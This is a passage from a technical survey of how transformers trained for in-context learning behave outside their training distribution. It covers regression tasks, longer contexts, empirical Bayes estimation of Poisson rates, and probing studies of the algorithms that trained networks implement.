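This failure doesn't count against the claim that the transformer has learned linear regression, because linear regression would fail too. With normally distributed inputs, $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated, so a linear rule could not predict $x^2$ even with unlimited data. The result also supports a limited version of the claim, because the transformer continued to act like linear regression on contexts that no linear function could have produced.

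The error curve also suggests that the transformers behave like least squares. For those trained on linear or quadratic functions, the error on unfamiliar types peaked at 20 examples, which is also the number of inputs. Least squares has the same peak. With 20 examples, it fits the context exactly, including any part of the outputs that doesn't depend linearly on the inputs, and this can produce very large coefficients. A strong ridge penalty would flatten the peak. However, Wang and colleagues compared only average errors, not individual predictions.

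Unfamiliar labels are a milder change than unfamiliar functions. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used vectors as labels and a linear function of the input to determine the correct one. Training on a wider variety of label vectors helped the transformer use new ones, which it could copy from the context. When the researchers replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, the extra variety no longer helped.

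In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) studied how a transformer trained on several types of function chooses between them. They trained one transformer on linear functions of 20 inputs, half with all coefficients nonzero and half with only two nonzero. After 16 examples, it predicted about as well on each kind as a transformer trained on that kind alone. Transformers trained on one kind did badly on the other, although both kinds are linear. On functions with about four nonzero coefficients, the mixed model's predictions lay between those of the two single-kind models, much as a Bayes estimator would average two explanations that both remain plausible.

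Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a transformer on lines and sine waves, then tested it on weighted sums of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated, but when both contributed substantially they were erratic and matched neither the examples nor any sensible compromise. A transformer trained only on lines at least came close to the line of best fit.

Kwon and colleagues found that a transformer could solve tasks between its training subspaces. Those tasks were still linear, because the sum of two linear functions is linear, but a line plus a wave belongs to neither training type. If the training data contain no noise, a line plus a wave also has zero probability under every training task. The Bayes formula then gives no answer, and the training loss does not constrain what the network does on it.

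Wang and colleagues report more orderly behaviour. Their transformer trained on all three types did about as well on new types as the best of the three specialists, even on sums of linear and quadratic functions. They explain this with a formula for an ideal model trained on several clusters of linear tasks. If $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi_\beta$ are the shares of two clusters in training, the weights of the clusters after the model has seen a context satisfy

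$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta} = \frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\,\exp\bigl(\Psi_{\text{input}} + \Psi_{\text{fit}}\bigr).$$

Under mild conditions, $\Psi_{\text{fit}}$ is zero or positive if cluster $\alpha$ fits the labels at least as well as cluster $\beta$. In long contexts, $\Psi_{\text{input}}$ favours the cluster whose training inputs lie closer to those in the context. The two terms can favour different clusters, so if training paired certain inputs with certain tasks, new inputs can mislead even an ideal Bayes estimator.

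The two studies partly disagree about mixed training. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues' mixture includes neural networks, which are flexible enough to approximate many other functions, while neither a line nor a single wave can approximate the sum of the two. Another is that Yadlowsky and colleagues plotted individual predictions, which can reveal erratic errors that averages hide. Training on lines, waves and small networks together, then testing on sums of lines and waves, would show which explanation is right.

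### How large a shift do the guarantees allow?

*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* proves that some shifts are harmless for a large enough transformer with enough training data. The proof treats the transformer as an approximation to the Bayes estimator for its training tasks. If the true functions never exceed $R$ in size, the transformer's expected squared error on the test tasks, not counting noise in the new label, is at most

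$$4R\sqrt{(\chi^2 + 1)\,\mathcal{E}} \;+\; 2 \times (\text{squared error of the Bayes estimator on the test tasks}).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the transformer's excess loss over the Bayes estimator on training tasks. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how much more common some tasks are in the test than they were in training, and is zero if the task distribution is the same. If the test uses only a fraction $q$ of the training tasks, in their original proportions, then $\chi^2 + 1 = 1/q$. With $R = 1$ and $\mathcal{E} = 10^{-6}$, the first term is 0.004 without a shift and 0.04 if the test uses only 1% of the training tasks.

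Only the first term contains the divergence, and more training and a larger network can make that term as small as desired. The second term shrinks as the context grows, at the best possible rate for the difficulty of the test tasks. A transformer trained on a mixture of smooth and rough functions therefore needs fewer examples to learn the smooth ones, even without a label for which kind it has been given. In the accompanying experiment, the error fell as the functions became smoother and was nearly the same with and without a shift. The theorem assumes that training finds the best transformer of a given size, which gradient-based training may not do.

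The divergence is finite only if the test tasks were reasonably common in training. The table gives $\chi^2 + 1$ for some simple changes. The rows with normal coefficients only illustrate the divergence; the theorem doesn't apply to them because it also requires functions of bounded size.

| Training tasks | Test tasks | $\chi^2 + 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two coefficients, uniform between −1 and 1 | Uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 | 4 |
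| Two coefficients, uniform between −1 and 1 | Uniform between −1.1 and 1.1 | Infinite |
| Five standard normal coefficients | 1.2 times as large | 1.7 |
| Five standard normal coefficients | 10 times as large | Infinite |
| Linear functions | Quadratic functions | Infinite |

The divergence becomes infinite once normally distributed test coefficients are about 1.41 times as large as those in training. Training can still produce coefficients of any size, but large ones are then too rare for a low training loss to guarantee anything about them. The tenfold increases in the least-squares and straight-line experiments far exceed this limit, as does the largest displacement of the mixture centres in the study by Chen and colleagues. The divergence is also infinite when test inputs come from a region that training never covered, because a task in this theorem includes the distribution of its inputs.

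The robustness theorem and the abrupt collapse are compatible because the theorem covers changes in how often familiar tasks occur, while the collapse happens on tasks that were absent from training or extremely rare. A developer who expects larger coefficients can include them in training, but this makes the model less precise on small ones. When Naim and colleagues trained a model on values between −10 and 10, its error on coefficients across that range was 0.49, far below the original model's, but its error on coefficients between −1 and 1 was 0.13, far above the original's.

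## Does the estimator keep improving with more data than it saw in training?

In a regular problem with a fixed number of unknowns, a good estimator's typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations, so four times as much data halves the error. A Bayes estimator improves at the same rate once the data outweigh its prior, provided the prior doesn't rule out the true values. A transformer can process a dataset of any size, but its training doesn't ensure that its estimates keep improving at this rate on datasets larger than those it trained on.

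Coin flips show how a network can fall short of Laplace's rule on larger samples without getting worse. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the data, so after seven heads in ten flips it estimates the coin's bias as 8/12, or 0.67. After 70 heads in 100 flips it gives 71/102, or 0.70, because the two imaginary flips count for less. Suppose a network trained only on sets of ten flips has learned to compute $(10s+1)/12$, where $s$ is the share of heads. This matches Laplace's rule at ten flips, but after 70 heads in 100 flips the network still returns 0.67. The table gives the mean squared error of both rules for a coin with a true bias of 0.7.

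| Flips | Rule frozen at ten flips | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0157 | 0.0157 |
| 40 | 0.0048 | 0.0049 |
| 100 | 0.0026 | 0.0020 |
| 1,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.00002 |

The frozen rule's error levels off at 0.0011, the square of its permanent bias of 0.033. At four times the training size, the frozen rule is still slightly the better of the two. A test at that size, like the one in Chen and colleagues' Gaussian mixture study, would therefore miss the problem, but at a hundred times the training size the errors differ by a factor of six.

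A network may also fail on large samples for a non-statistical reason, since longer inputs can contain position codes that never occurred in training.

### Unfamiliar position codes

Many transformers add a vector to each token to mark its position in the sequence. The order of independent data points carries no information, so an estimator doesn't need these vectors. A model trained on at most 44 examples has never processed the vector for position 45, so training hasn't determined how it responds to that vector.

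Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this on linear regression with an unknown noise level. Their transformer predicts $y$ and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. They trained it on contexts of at most 44 examples, then compared its uncertainty estimates with those of the Bayes estimator on contexts of up to 100.

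Without positional encodings, the estimates stayed close to the Bayes estimator's beyond 44 examples. With GPT-2's standard encodings, performance dropped sharply beyond that point. In two further versions, the experimenters shifted all the encodings in a training context by a random amount, up to 22 positions in one version and up to 100 in the other. This exposed the model to encodings for later positions without lengthening the training contexts. Performance improved greatly at the positions whose encodings had occurred in training, which is good evidence that the encodings caused most of the failure.

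The codes do not explain everything, because a model trained without them on contexts of 45 to 100 examples still did worse on contexts of fewer than 20. The best estimate from a small sample depends heavily on the prior, and a model that always had at least 45 examples had little chance to learn this.

Liu and colleagues also note that the GPT-2 software used in several earlier studies, including *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, adds position encodings by default. They suspect this explains some of the unexpected errors other researchers have reported on long contexts. A clean test should also ensure that the longer inputs contain no other unfamiliar material, as *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) does in its comparison of nine position encodings.

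More recently, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, estimated how long the training inputs need to be. They study idealised transformers whose position codes repeat after a fixed number of places. They prove that if two such transformers, say a trained one and a correct one, agree on all inputs up to some length $N$, they approximately agree on all longer inputs. For any long input, they construct a short one with nearly the same proportions of each token, so each transformer responds almost identically to both inputs. In the one-layer case, one of the two terms that set $N$ grows with the seventh power of the repeat period. Such bounds are usually loose, and this one assumes a finite vocabulary of tokens, but like the experiments, it favours simple position codes.

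The theorem guarantees that the two transformers disagree by less than a fixed tolerance at every length. That is enough for a task where the model only has to avoid getting worse as inputs get longer. But an estimator's error should shrink towards zero as it gets more data, so a disagreement that is negligible at 100 data points can be the main source of error at a million.

### Variance falls by itself, but bias may not

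Removing the position codes does not solve the second problem, which is that the network learns a rule suited only to the dataset sizes it saw in training. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), which estimates the parameters of a model of human decision times, says that such networks implicitly learn features of their training data, including data size.

*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) explains why a network can keep improving on samples larger than those it saw in training. Nagler treats the trained network as a fixed formula that turns a dataset into a prediction, and splits its error into variance and bias. Variance comes from random differences between samples. Bias is the difference between the average prediction over many samples and the truth.

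Suppose that replacing one data point changes the prediction by at most $L n^{-\alpha}$. The prediction then stays, with high probability, within about

$$n^{1/2-\alpha}$$

of its average. In an attention layer with bounded inputs and weights, every data point receives a share of the attention of order $1/n$, so $\alpha = 1$ and the random part of the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Nagler proves this for a one-layer transformer, whatever values its weights have. Even a badly trained transformer would thus have less variance on larger samples. A falling error curve beyond the training range is therefore weak evidence that training has produced a statistical procedure.

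Bias depends on what the network has learned. Nagler shows that a predictor's bias can vanish for a rich class of relationships between $x$ and $y$ only if the predictor becomes local, meaning that as the sample grows, only data points near the query $x$ still influence the prediction. An experimenter could then replace the labels of distant points almost arbitrarily without changing the prediction.

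The simplest example is a smoother that averages the labels of all points within a fixed distance of the query. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $y$ equals 1 with probability $x^2$ and 0 otherwise. At $x = 0.5$ the true probability is 0.25, but the average over all points within 0.3 is 0.28, however many points there are. The mean squared error falls only from 0.0012 with 1,000 points to 0.0009 with 10,000. If the distance instead shrinks at the optimal rate of $n^{-1/5}$, to 0.19 for the larger sample, the error falls to 0.0002.

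Softmax attention gives more weight to points similar to the query, but it never reduces the combined influence of the distant ones to zero. The bias of a fixed transformer should therefore stop falling at some point. Nagler checked this with TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data trained on simulated datasets of up to 1,023 rows. On a simulated problem with five inputs, its variance fell in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rows. Its squared bias fell until about 1,000 rows, roughly the largest size it saw in training, and then levelled off. When Nagler gave the model only the nearest neighbours of each query, the bias kept falling, but the variance was slightly higher.

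An estimator needs to be local only when the class of possible relationships is rich. Least squares is not local, because distant points are informative about a straight line, but it has no bias on linear data. A transformer that had learned least squares would not need to become local either. The other half of the argument does apply to regression and mixtures, because a network's average prediction can settle on a wrong value there too, as the frozen coin rule does.

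One way round the problem is to separate the part of a network that summarises the data from the part that draws the inference. In *It Just Takes Two*, Wehenkel, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) train a summarising network on sets of at most two observations. The network averages its representations of the individual observations, and its summaries work for sets of any size. The researchers still adjust the inference part with separate training on precomputed summaries before applying the result to sets of thousands of observations.

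### Uncertainty has to shrink as well

Some estimators return a posterior distribution, whose width should also shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$ in regular problems. If the error in its centre stays constant, its intervals contain the truth less often as $n$ grows. Suppose a network estimates the mean of normal data with variance 1 and is always off by 0.05. With 16 data points, the posterior standard deviation is 0.25, and a nominal 95% interval still contains the true mean about 95% of the time. With 1,600 points, the standard deviation is 0.025, and the interval contains the true mean only 48% of the time.

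In *Sample-Size Extrapolation in Simulation-Based Inference via Statistical Scaling*, Sun, Fang and Nicholls (2026) measured such effects in networks that average a representation of each data point, a simpler design than a transformer. They trained on datasets of 5 to 20 observations and tested on datasets of up to 100, using six benchmark problems with known reference posteriors. Every network received the logarithm of $n$ as an input, but those that had to learn the effect of $n$ from this input extrapolated poorly. Tripling the amount of training and tuning the learning rate did not change the ranking of methods outside the training range.

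Their remedy is to let the network learn the distribution of

$$z = \sqrt{n}\,(\theta - c),$$

where $\theta$ is the unknown parameter and $c$ a centre computed from the data. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ to recover $\theta$ makes the posterior shrink at the right rate. When the network also had to learn the centre, the error in its posterior mean, measured in reference standard deviations, grew with sample size on all six problems. Using a classical estimate as the centre, with a small learned correction, stopped this growth, and the resulting posteriors were the closest to the reference at both 50 and 100 observations.

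Most of this robustness comes from the classical estimate. On three problems where Sun and colleagues removed the learned correction, the simpler version did as well or slightly better. Their method also assumes that the posterior shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and it did worse when the true posterior shrank like $1/n$, until they corrected the rate. Even on some of the regular problems, its 95% regions contained the true parameter less than 95% of the time.

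As the sample of human genome data grew, the networks without a built-in centre drifted away from an estimate based on all the data, and one of them hardly narrowed its posterior. This comparison favours the new method because its built-in centre is the same kind of estimate. On an independent test, predicting held-out data, the new method only matched the best of the other networks.

Liu and colleagues' regression models also had difficulty when the data should have corrected a wrong prior. The noise level in training was typically around 1, and the researchers tested the models at levels of about 0.5, 2 and 4. The Bayes estimator for the training distribution starts from the wrong noise level and moves towards the right one as examples accumulate. The transformers matched this estimator on familiar tasks but departed from it when the noise level was far from that in training. A model trained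 on 65,536 tasks departed from it less than one trained on 4,096.

### When more data should make predictions worse

Causes outside the network can also make error rise in longer contexts. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) studies contexts whose examples follow one regression vector, $\beta$, while the answer to the query follows another, $\tilde\beta$. Let $\kappa$ be the length of $\tilde\beta$ divided by that of $\beta$, and $\vartheta$ the angle between them.

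With no data, ridge regression predicts zero and has an expected squared error of $\kappa^2\|\beta\|^2$ if the inputs vary equally in all directions. With unlimited data it recovers $\beta$ exactly, and the error is

$$\|\beta-\tilde\beta\|^2 = (1 - 2\kappa\cos\vartheta + \kappa^2)\,\|\beta\|^2.$$

More data therefore helps only if $\kappa\cos\vartheta > 1/2$. For example, if all coefficients shrink to 40% of their original size, the error rises from $0.16\|\beta\|^2$ to $0.36\|\beta\|^2$ as the context grows. If only the direction changes, more data helps when the angle is below 60 degrees.

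Nguyen and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on about a million regression vectors in 32 dimensions, then tested it under a shift in the relation between inputs and outputs. Its errors closely followed the theory for ridge regression, falling with context length when the shift was weak and rising when it was strong. A correct estimator's errors would also rise under a strong shift, so a test of generalisation to larger samples must either keep the relation the same throughout the context and the query or compare the model with an estimator that faces the same change.

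The agreement was weaker when the inputs varied more in some directions than in others. A transformer trained on inputs that varied equally in all directions had much larger errors at intermediate context lengths than the theory predicts for ordinary ridge regression. A transformer trained on the uneven inputs followed the theory for ridge regression with a penalty adapted to those inputs.

### Estimating many rates at once

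Empirical Bayes estimation of Poisson rates shows more clearly what a transformer does with extra data, because researchers have both a theory of the ideal estimator and experiments on longer inputs. Suppose each of $n$ hockey players has a hidden scoring rate $\theta_i$, drawn from an unknown distribution $G$. The number of goals player $i$ scores in a season, $X_i$, follows a Poisson distribution with rate $\theta_i$. Here, one task is one distribution $G$, and the context is the list of $n$ counts. The model has to estimate all $n$ rates.

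The obvious estimate of a player's rate is the player's own count, but it ignores the other players. If most of those with ten goals were lucky, their rates are typically below ten, and the counts of the whole group contain information about this. Let $f_G(x)$ be the probability that a random player scores $x$ goals. For a player with $x$ goals, someone who knew $G$ could multiply $x+1$ by the ratio of two such probabilities, which gives the best possible estimate:

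$$\theta_G(x) = \frac{f_G(x+1)}{f_G(x)}\,(x+1).$$

Empirical Bayes methods are designed to approximate this estimator without knowing $G$. Their regret is their mean squared error minus that of $\theta_G$.

Herbert Robbins proposed replacing the two probabilities with the observed numbers of players. If 20 players scored three goals and 10 scored four, the estimate for a player with three goals is $4 \times 10/20 = 2$. The method is unstable because this estimate would be zero if nobody had scored four goals. The strongest classical alternative, the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimator (NPMLE), finds the distribution of rates that makes all the counts most probable and then applies the formula for $\theta_G$. It is accurate but slow.

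*Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers* (Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy, 2025) trained small transformers with 18 and 24 layers on simulated versions of this problem. The models had no positional encodings and no causal mask. Every training context had 512 counts, with rates between 0 and 50 drawn from two broad families of random distributions. The tests used between 128 and 2,048 counts, up to four times the training length.

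On new distributions from one of the training families, the regret of both transformers fell as the number of counts grew, and it continued to fall beyond 512. NPMLE improved more than the transformers on the longest inputs. The same pattern held for the distribution in this range that is hardest for an estimator that knows the distribution, where the transformers' regret was comparable to NPMLE's. On a third family, which places random weights on an evenly spaced grid of rates, the transformers had at most half of NPMLE's regret at 512, 1,024 and 2,048 counts. They were also about a hundred times faster.

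Teh and colleagues then applied the trained models to real counts without further training. For hockey, the models predicted each player's goals in the next season. For baseball and books, they predicted the rest of a season or text from its beginning. The table gives the average percentage by which each method lowered the root mean squared error relative to using the raw count.

| Data | NPMLE | 18 layers | 24 layers |
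|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey, all players | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Baseball, batting | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Baseball, pitching | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Word counts in books | 10.8 | 10.4 | 11.4 |

The transformers' advantage over NPMLE was small here. It was not statistically significant for hockey players as a whole, and on books the 18-layer model did worse than NPMLE. Still, models trained only on simulated data matched the best classical method on real data.

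### Why one prior can work for every distribution

A Bayes estimator depends on its prior, so it is surprising that one trained model works on so many distributions. Cannella and colleagues call a training prior universal if its Bayes estimator has vanishing regret for every distribution $G$ on the allowed range. Their own universal prior puts random weights on a few random rates. The number of rates needs to grow only like $\log n/\log\log n$, and they used ten for 512 counts. A few rates are enough because Poisson noise blurs the differences between distributions, so for any $G$ on the range, some mixture of a few rates gives almost the same distribution of counts.

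Their guarantee for this prior, that regret shrinks almost as fast as $1/n$, is an upper bound of

$$C\,\frac{(\log n)^3}{n\,(\log\log n)^2},$$

where $C$ depends on the upper limit of the rates. No estimator can beat this worst case by more than a factor of about $\log n$.

The proof uses posterior contraction, the tendency of a posterior to concentrate around the truth as data accumulate. Suppose the prior gives the neighbourhood of the true distribution a probability of only $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion, and each count favours the truth over a rival distribution by 0.1 on average in log-likelihood. After 200 counts the evidence has offset the low prior probability, and after 400 the rival typically has a relative weight of about $e^{-20}$. In general, if the neighbourhood has prior probability $e^{-E}$, the posterior rules out distributions at a distance $r$ from the truth once $n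 r^2$ exceeds about $E$, so the remaining squared distance is about $E/n$. For the universal prior, $E$ grows only like a power of $\log n$.

To estimate one player's rate, the Bayes estimator weights all candidate distributions by how well they fit the other players' counts, averages them, and applies the formula for $\theta_G$ to the average. When contraction brings this average close to the true $G$, the estimate is close to the one that someone who knew $G$ would make.

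### Longer inputs and the fractional posterior

The same theory explains what happens when the input is longer than in training. A transformer with softmax attention, no position codes and no mask computes only averages over tokens. It gives the same answers for a dataset as for ten copies of that dataset, so its output depends on the share of each count and not on the number of counts. Let $\mu(x)$ be the share of counts equal to $x$. At the training length, the likelihood of a candidate distribution is

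$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_G(X_i) = \exp\Bigl(n \sum_x \mu(x) \log f_G(x)\Bigr).$$

A model trained only at length $n$ has the factor $n$ built into its weights. On an input of length $n_{\text{test}}$ the shares become more precise, but the factor stays the same. The model therefore behaves as if the likelihood were

$$\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n_{\text{test}}} f_G(X_i)\Bigr)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{n_{\text{test}}}.$$

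Statisticians call the result a fractional posterior. The 2,048 counts influence it only as much as 512 counts would, but their proportions are more accurate than 512 counts usually give. The frozen coin rule is a smaller example. Raising the likelihood of 70 heads and 30 tails to the power 1/10 gives the likelihood of seven heads and three tails, and therefore the estimate 0.67.

Cannella and colleagues prove that a fractional posterior still contracts around the truth, but at a rate set by the training length $n$. For the ideal estimator, the upper bound on the regret stays at about $1/n$, apart from logarithms, and does not fall to $1/n_{\text{test}}$. This bound allows the regret to plateau at that level but doesn't prove that it does. In the coin example, the permanent squared bias is $(1-2p)^2/(n+2)^2$ for a coin of bias $p$. It shrinks like $1/n^2$, so a longer training context would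 lower the error floor considerably in that case.

To test the prediction about $\alpha$ directly, they trained transformers on short lists of distributions, for which a computer can calculate the exact Bayes estimator. They then compared the transformers' estimates on longer inputs with those of fractional posteriors for many values of $\alpha$. For each combination of training and test length, the match was closest when $\alpha$ was about $n/n_{\text{test}}$. This is strong evidence about the rule these models apply, because the comparison uses individual estimates and not only their average error. The evidence is less direct for models trained on the universal prior, since the tested models were trained only on short lists. The regret of the universal-prior models kept falling beyond 512 counts but showed signs of levelling off on the longest inputs.

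Giving the network $n$ as an input would remove this architectural obstacle. But the results of Sun and colleagues suggest that this is not enough if training covers only a narrow range of $n$, because the network still has to extrapolate how $n$ affects the answer.

### A Bayes estimator can be a general procedure

For Poisson rates, one estimator can satisfy both the broad-prior and general-procedure hypotheses. Cannella and colleagues show that, at every sample size, there is a universal prior whose Bayes estimator has the lowest possible worst-case regret over all distributions on the range. They also prove that when the upper limit of the rates is a whole number of at least 3, some other estimator does at least as well as NPMLE, which uses no such prior, for every distribution and better for some. No estimator improves on the Bayes estimator for the universal prior in this way.

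Ridge regression is a Bayes estimator with a normal prior. Because that prior covers every regression vector, the estimate approaches the true vector as the data grows, whichever vector that is. So if a transformer computes a Bayes estimator, that does not necessarily mean it has overfitted. How general the estimator is depends on which tasks its prior covers.

The universal prior covers every distribution of rates up to a fixed limit, but none that include higher rates. Cannella and colleagues extend the result to distributions without a limit, if high rates are rare enough, by letting the range of training rates grow with $\log n$. Covering more distributions can make the estimates worse. When Teh and colleagues varied the upper limit at random between 10 and 150 during training, regret on distributions with a limit of 50 rose by 18.5% for the 18-layer model and 23.4% for the 24-layer model,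 though both still beat NPMLE.

Cannella and colleagues also derive a number of simulated datasets that is enough to guarantee their regret bound if the learner fits those datasets as well as possible. This number grows faster than any power of $n$, and they leave open whether far fewer would be enough.

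## What does the inside of a trained model show?

A behavioural test compares a model's answers with those of a known estimator, but only on the tasks the experimenter chose. The weights and activations could in principle show how the model computes those answers. If it carries out the steps of least squares, for example, it should also solve regression problems that nobody has tried on it.

Arguments of this kind often confuse three claims: that some setting of the weights implements an algorithm, that training finds such weights, and that the trained model still runs the algorithm on unfamiliar tasks. The EM theorem of Chen and colleagues, for example, supports only the first claim.

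### A gradient step in one attention layer

Much of the early work looked for gradient descent, because a layer of linear attention can carry out one step of it exactly. For a context of $n$ pairs, take the loss

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2.$$

A gradient step moves $w$ in the direction that lowers this loss fastest, by an amount that depends on the step size $\eta$:

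$$w' = w - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i} (w\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

Starting from $w = 0$, the first step gives $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction at a new input $x$ is then

$$w_1\cdot x = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

A linear attention layer computes exactly this sum if the new input serves as the query, the context inputs as the keys, and the labels multiplied by $\eta/n$ as the values. The layer can also predict each context input's label in the same way and subtract the prediction from the actual label. The next layer works on the remaining errors, so a stack of $k$ layers takes $k$ gradient steps.

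The two data points (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.8) from the earlier example have a least squares slope of 0.96. With a step size of 0.3, gradient descent reaches 0.72, 0.90 and 0.945 after one, two and three steps, since each step removes three quarters of the remaining error. Doubling the inputs and labels leaves the least squares slope at 0.96, but the same three steps now give 2.88, −2.88 and 8.64, because the step size is too large for the new inputs and each step doubles the error. Even a transformer that ran gradient descent perfectly would fail on inputs of an unfamiliar scale if training had fixed its step size.

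### What the early studies compared

Von Oswald and colleagues published this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). They also trained single layers of linear attention, whose predictions nearly matched those of one well-tuned gradient step. Trained models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent, apparently because they also corrected for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. Ahn and colleagues (2023) then proved that one such layer minimizes its training loss by taking a single gradient step whose size may differ by direction. This brings the theory closer to what training finds, but only for a model that can compute little besides such a step.

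Akyürek and colleagues probed larger transformers for two quantities, the moment vector $X^\top y$ and the least squares weights. A probe is a small model trained to recover a quantity from another network's activations while that network's weights stay fixed. A probe with a hidden layer recovered both quantities better than a linear probe did, which indicates that the transformer encodes them nonlinearly, unlike the hand-built constructions. For comparison, the researchers also probed a transformer trained on a single fixed regression vector, which does not need to learn from its context.

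Finding the moment vector does little to show which algorithm the model is running. The first gradient step is a multiple of it, and the ridge formula also uses it, so both hypotheses predict its presence.

Fu and colleagues (2023) compared the speed at which estimates improve from layer to layer. They read a prediction from each layer of a trained transformer and matched it to the steps of two iterative methods. The layers kept pace with Newton's method, a second-order method that repeatedly improves an approximate inverse $M$ of the matrix $S = X^\top X/n$:

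$$M' = 2M - M S M.$$

If Newton's method and gradient descent start from the same step size, $k$ Newton updates achieve as much as $2^k$ gradient steps, so ten updates match 1,024 steps. The result is good evidence that the transformer does not run one step of plain gradient descent per layer, but weaker evidence that it runs Newton's method, because another fast method could improve at a similar rate.

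### Different solvers from repeated training

Gradient descent and Newton's method both approximate a division by repeated multiplication and addition. For a straight line with an intercept, least squares needs only one division. Its prediction at a new input $u$ is

$$\hat y(u) = \bar y + \frac{C}{V}\,(u - \bar x),$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages in the context, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ their covariance with the labels.

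Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, builds a two-layer linear-attention transformer that computes this formula almost exactly, using an idea from Akyürek and colleagues. The division comes from layer normalisation, a standard component that subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Leaving aside the factor $u - \bar x$, the second layer produces the four entries

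$$(V,\; \epsilon C,\; -\epsilon C,\; -V),$$

with a very small $\epsilon$. Their mean is zero and their standard deviation is almost exactly $V/\sqrt 2$. After normalisation the second entry is therefore $\sqrt 2\,\epsilon\, C/V$, and the output weights can remove the constant. With $V = 2$, $C = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, for instance, the result is 0.5 to four decimal places.

To check whether training produces this solution, Hagiwara trained the same small architecture ten times with different data and starting weights. Each context held 50 noisy points, and the training target was the least squares prediction. If a network divides by $V$ as the construction does, the reciprocal of its layer-normalisation divisor should correlate with $1/V$. The correlation was above 0.9 in only two of the ten runs, and it was 0.51 in the most accurate run. Two other runs had nearly the same test error,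 0.00072 and 0.00074, but correlations of 0.91 and 0.10.

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) is a follow-up with a slightly different architecture. Its construction uses a mask that keeps the new input out of the sums over the context, so the formula no longer requires a long context. Again, two of ten runs had correlations above 0.9, and this time one of them was also the most accurate. Hagiwara regressed that network's output on ten quantities, including the three terms of the least squares formula. The coefficients of those three were 1.000, 1.000 and −1.003, and the others were all below 0.02 in absolute value.

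This network's internal computation was messier than the construction. One position in the sequence supplied the slope of the fitted line, and the other 50 together corrected its height. Both parts also contained terms that are not part of least squares, but these cancelled when the parts were added. For example, $\bar y/V$ had a coefficient of 0.72 in one part and −0.72 in the other.

These runs show that low error on familiar tasks does not identify the method a transformer has learned. Hagiwara found that four gradient steps with the best step size had an error of 0.000061, practically the same as the transformer's 0.000058. The method would matter on inputs with a larger spread, because the exact formula adjusts to a new $V$ and a fixed step size does not. Hagiwara measured test errors only on tasks like those in training, so the experiments do not show which runs would still have low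 error on such inputs.

The training setup also made the closed-form solution easier to find than usual. The targets were exact least squares predictions instead of noisy labels, and a penalty on some of the weights favoured compact solutions, although Hagiwara reports similar results without the penalty. The networks may also have had too few layers to carry out enough gradient steps.

### More iterations can remove a shortcut

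Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, study a case in which the number of iterations can distinguish a special-purpose rule from gradient descent, but the training loss cannot. Their linear transformer applies the same attention layer $k$ times, feeding each estimate of the regression vector into the next pass. The training loss depends only on the final estimate.

The training inputs vary equally in every direction, with a variance of either $\gamma_1$ or $\gamma_2$. There is no noise, and the context is infinitely long. For the best solutions, the trained weights then reduce to two numbers, $v$ and $\omega$, and one pass changes the estimate $\hat w$ of the true vector $\beta$ as follows:

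$$\hat w_{t+1} = \hat w_t - v\,\gamma\,(\omega\,\hat w_t - \beta).$$

With $\omega = 1$ this is gradient descent with step size $v$. With any other value of $\omega$ the passes head towards $\beta/\omega$, which is wrong. But the model stops after $k$ passes, so it can still be exactly right at that moment. Starting from zero, the final estimate is

$$\hat w_k = \frac{\beta}{\omega}\Bigl[1 - (1 - \gamma v \omega)^k\Bigr].$$

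Let $a$ be the average of the two training variances and $b$ half their difference. For even $k$, Xue and colleagues prove that the training loss is zero only if $v\omega = 1/a$ and $\omega = 1 - (b/a)^k$. At another input variance $\gamma$, the squared error per dimension is

$$\left(\frac{(1-\gamma/a)^k - (b/a)^k}{1 - (b/a)^k}\right)^2.$$

The table works this out for training variances of 0.5 and 1.5. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1.

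| Passes | $\omega$ | Error at 0.5 and 1.5 (training) | Error at 1.0 | Error at 1.8 | Error at 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.14 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.03 | 18.6 |

With two passes, the best solution is tuned to the two training variances and makes a large error even at a variance midway between them. With more passes, $\omega$ approaches 1 and the solution approaches ordinary gradient descent. The training loss is zero in all these cases, so a developer who watched only that loss would see no reason to use more than two passes.

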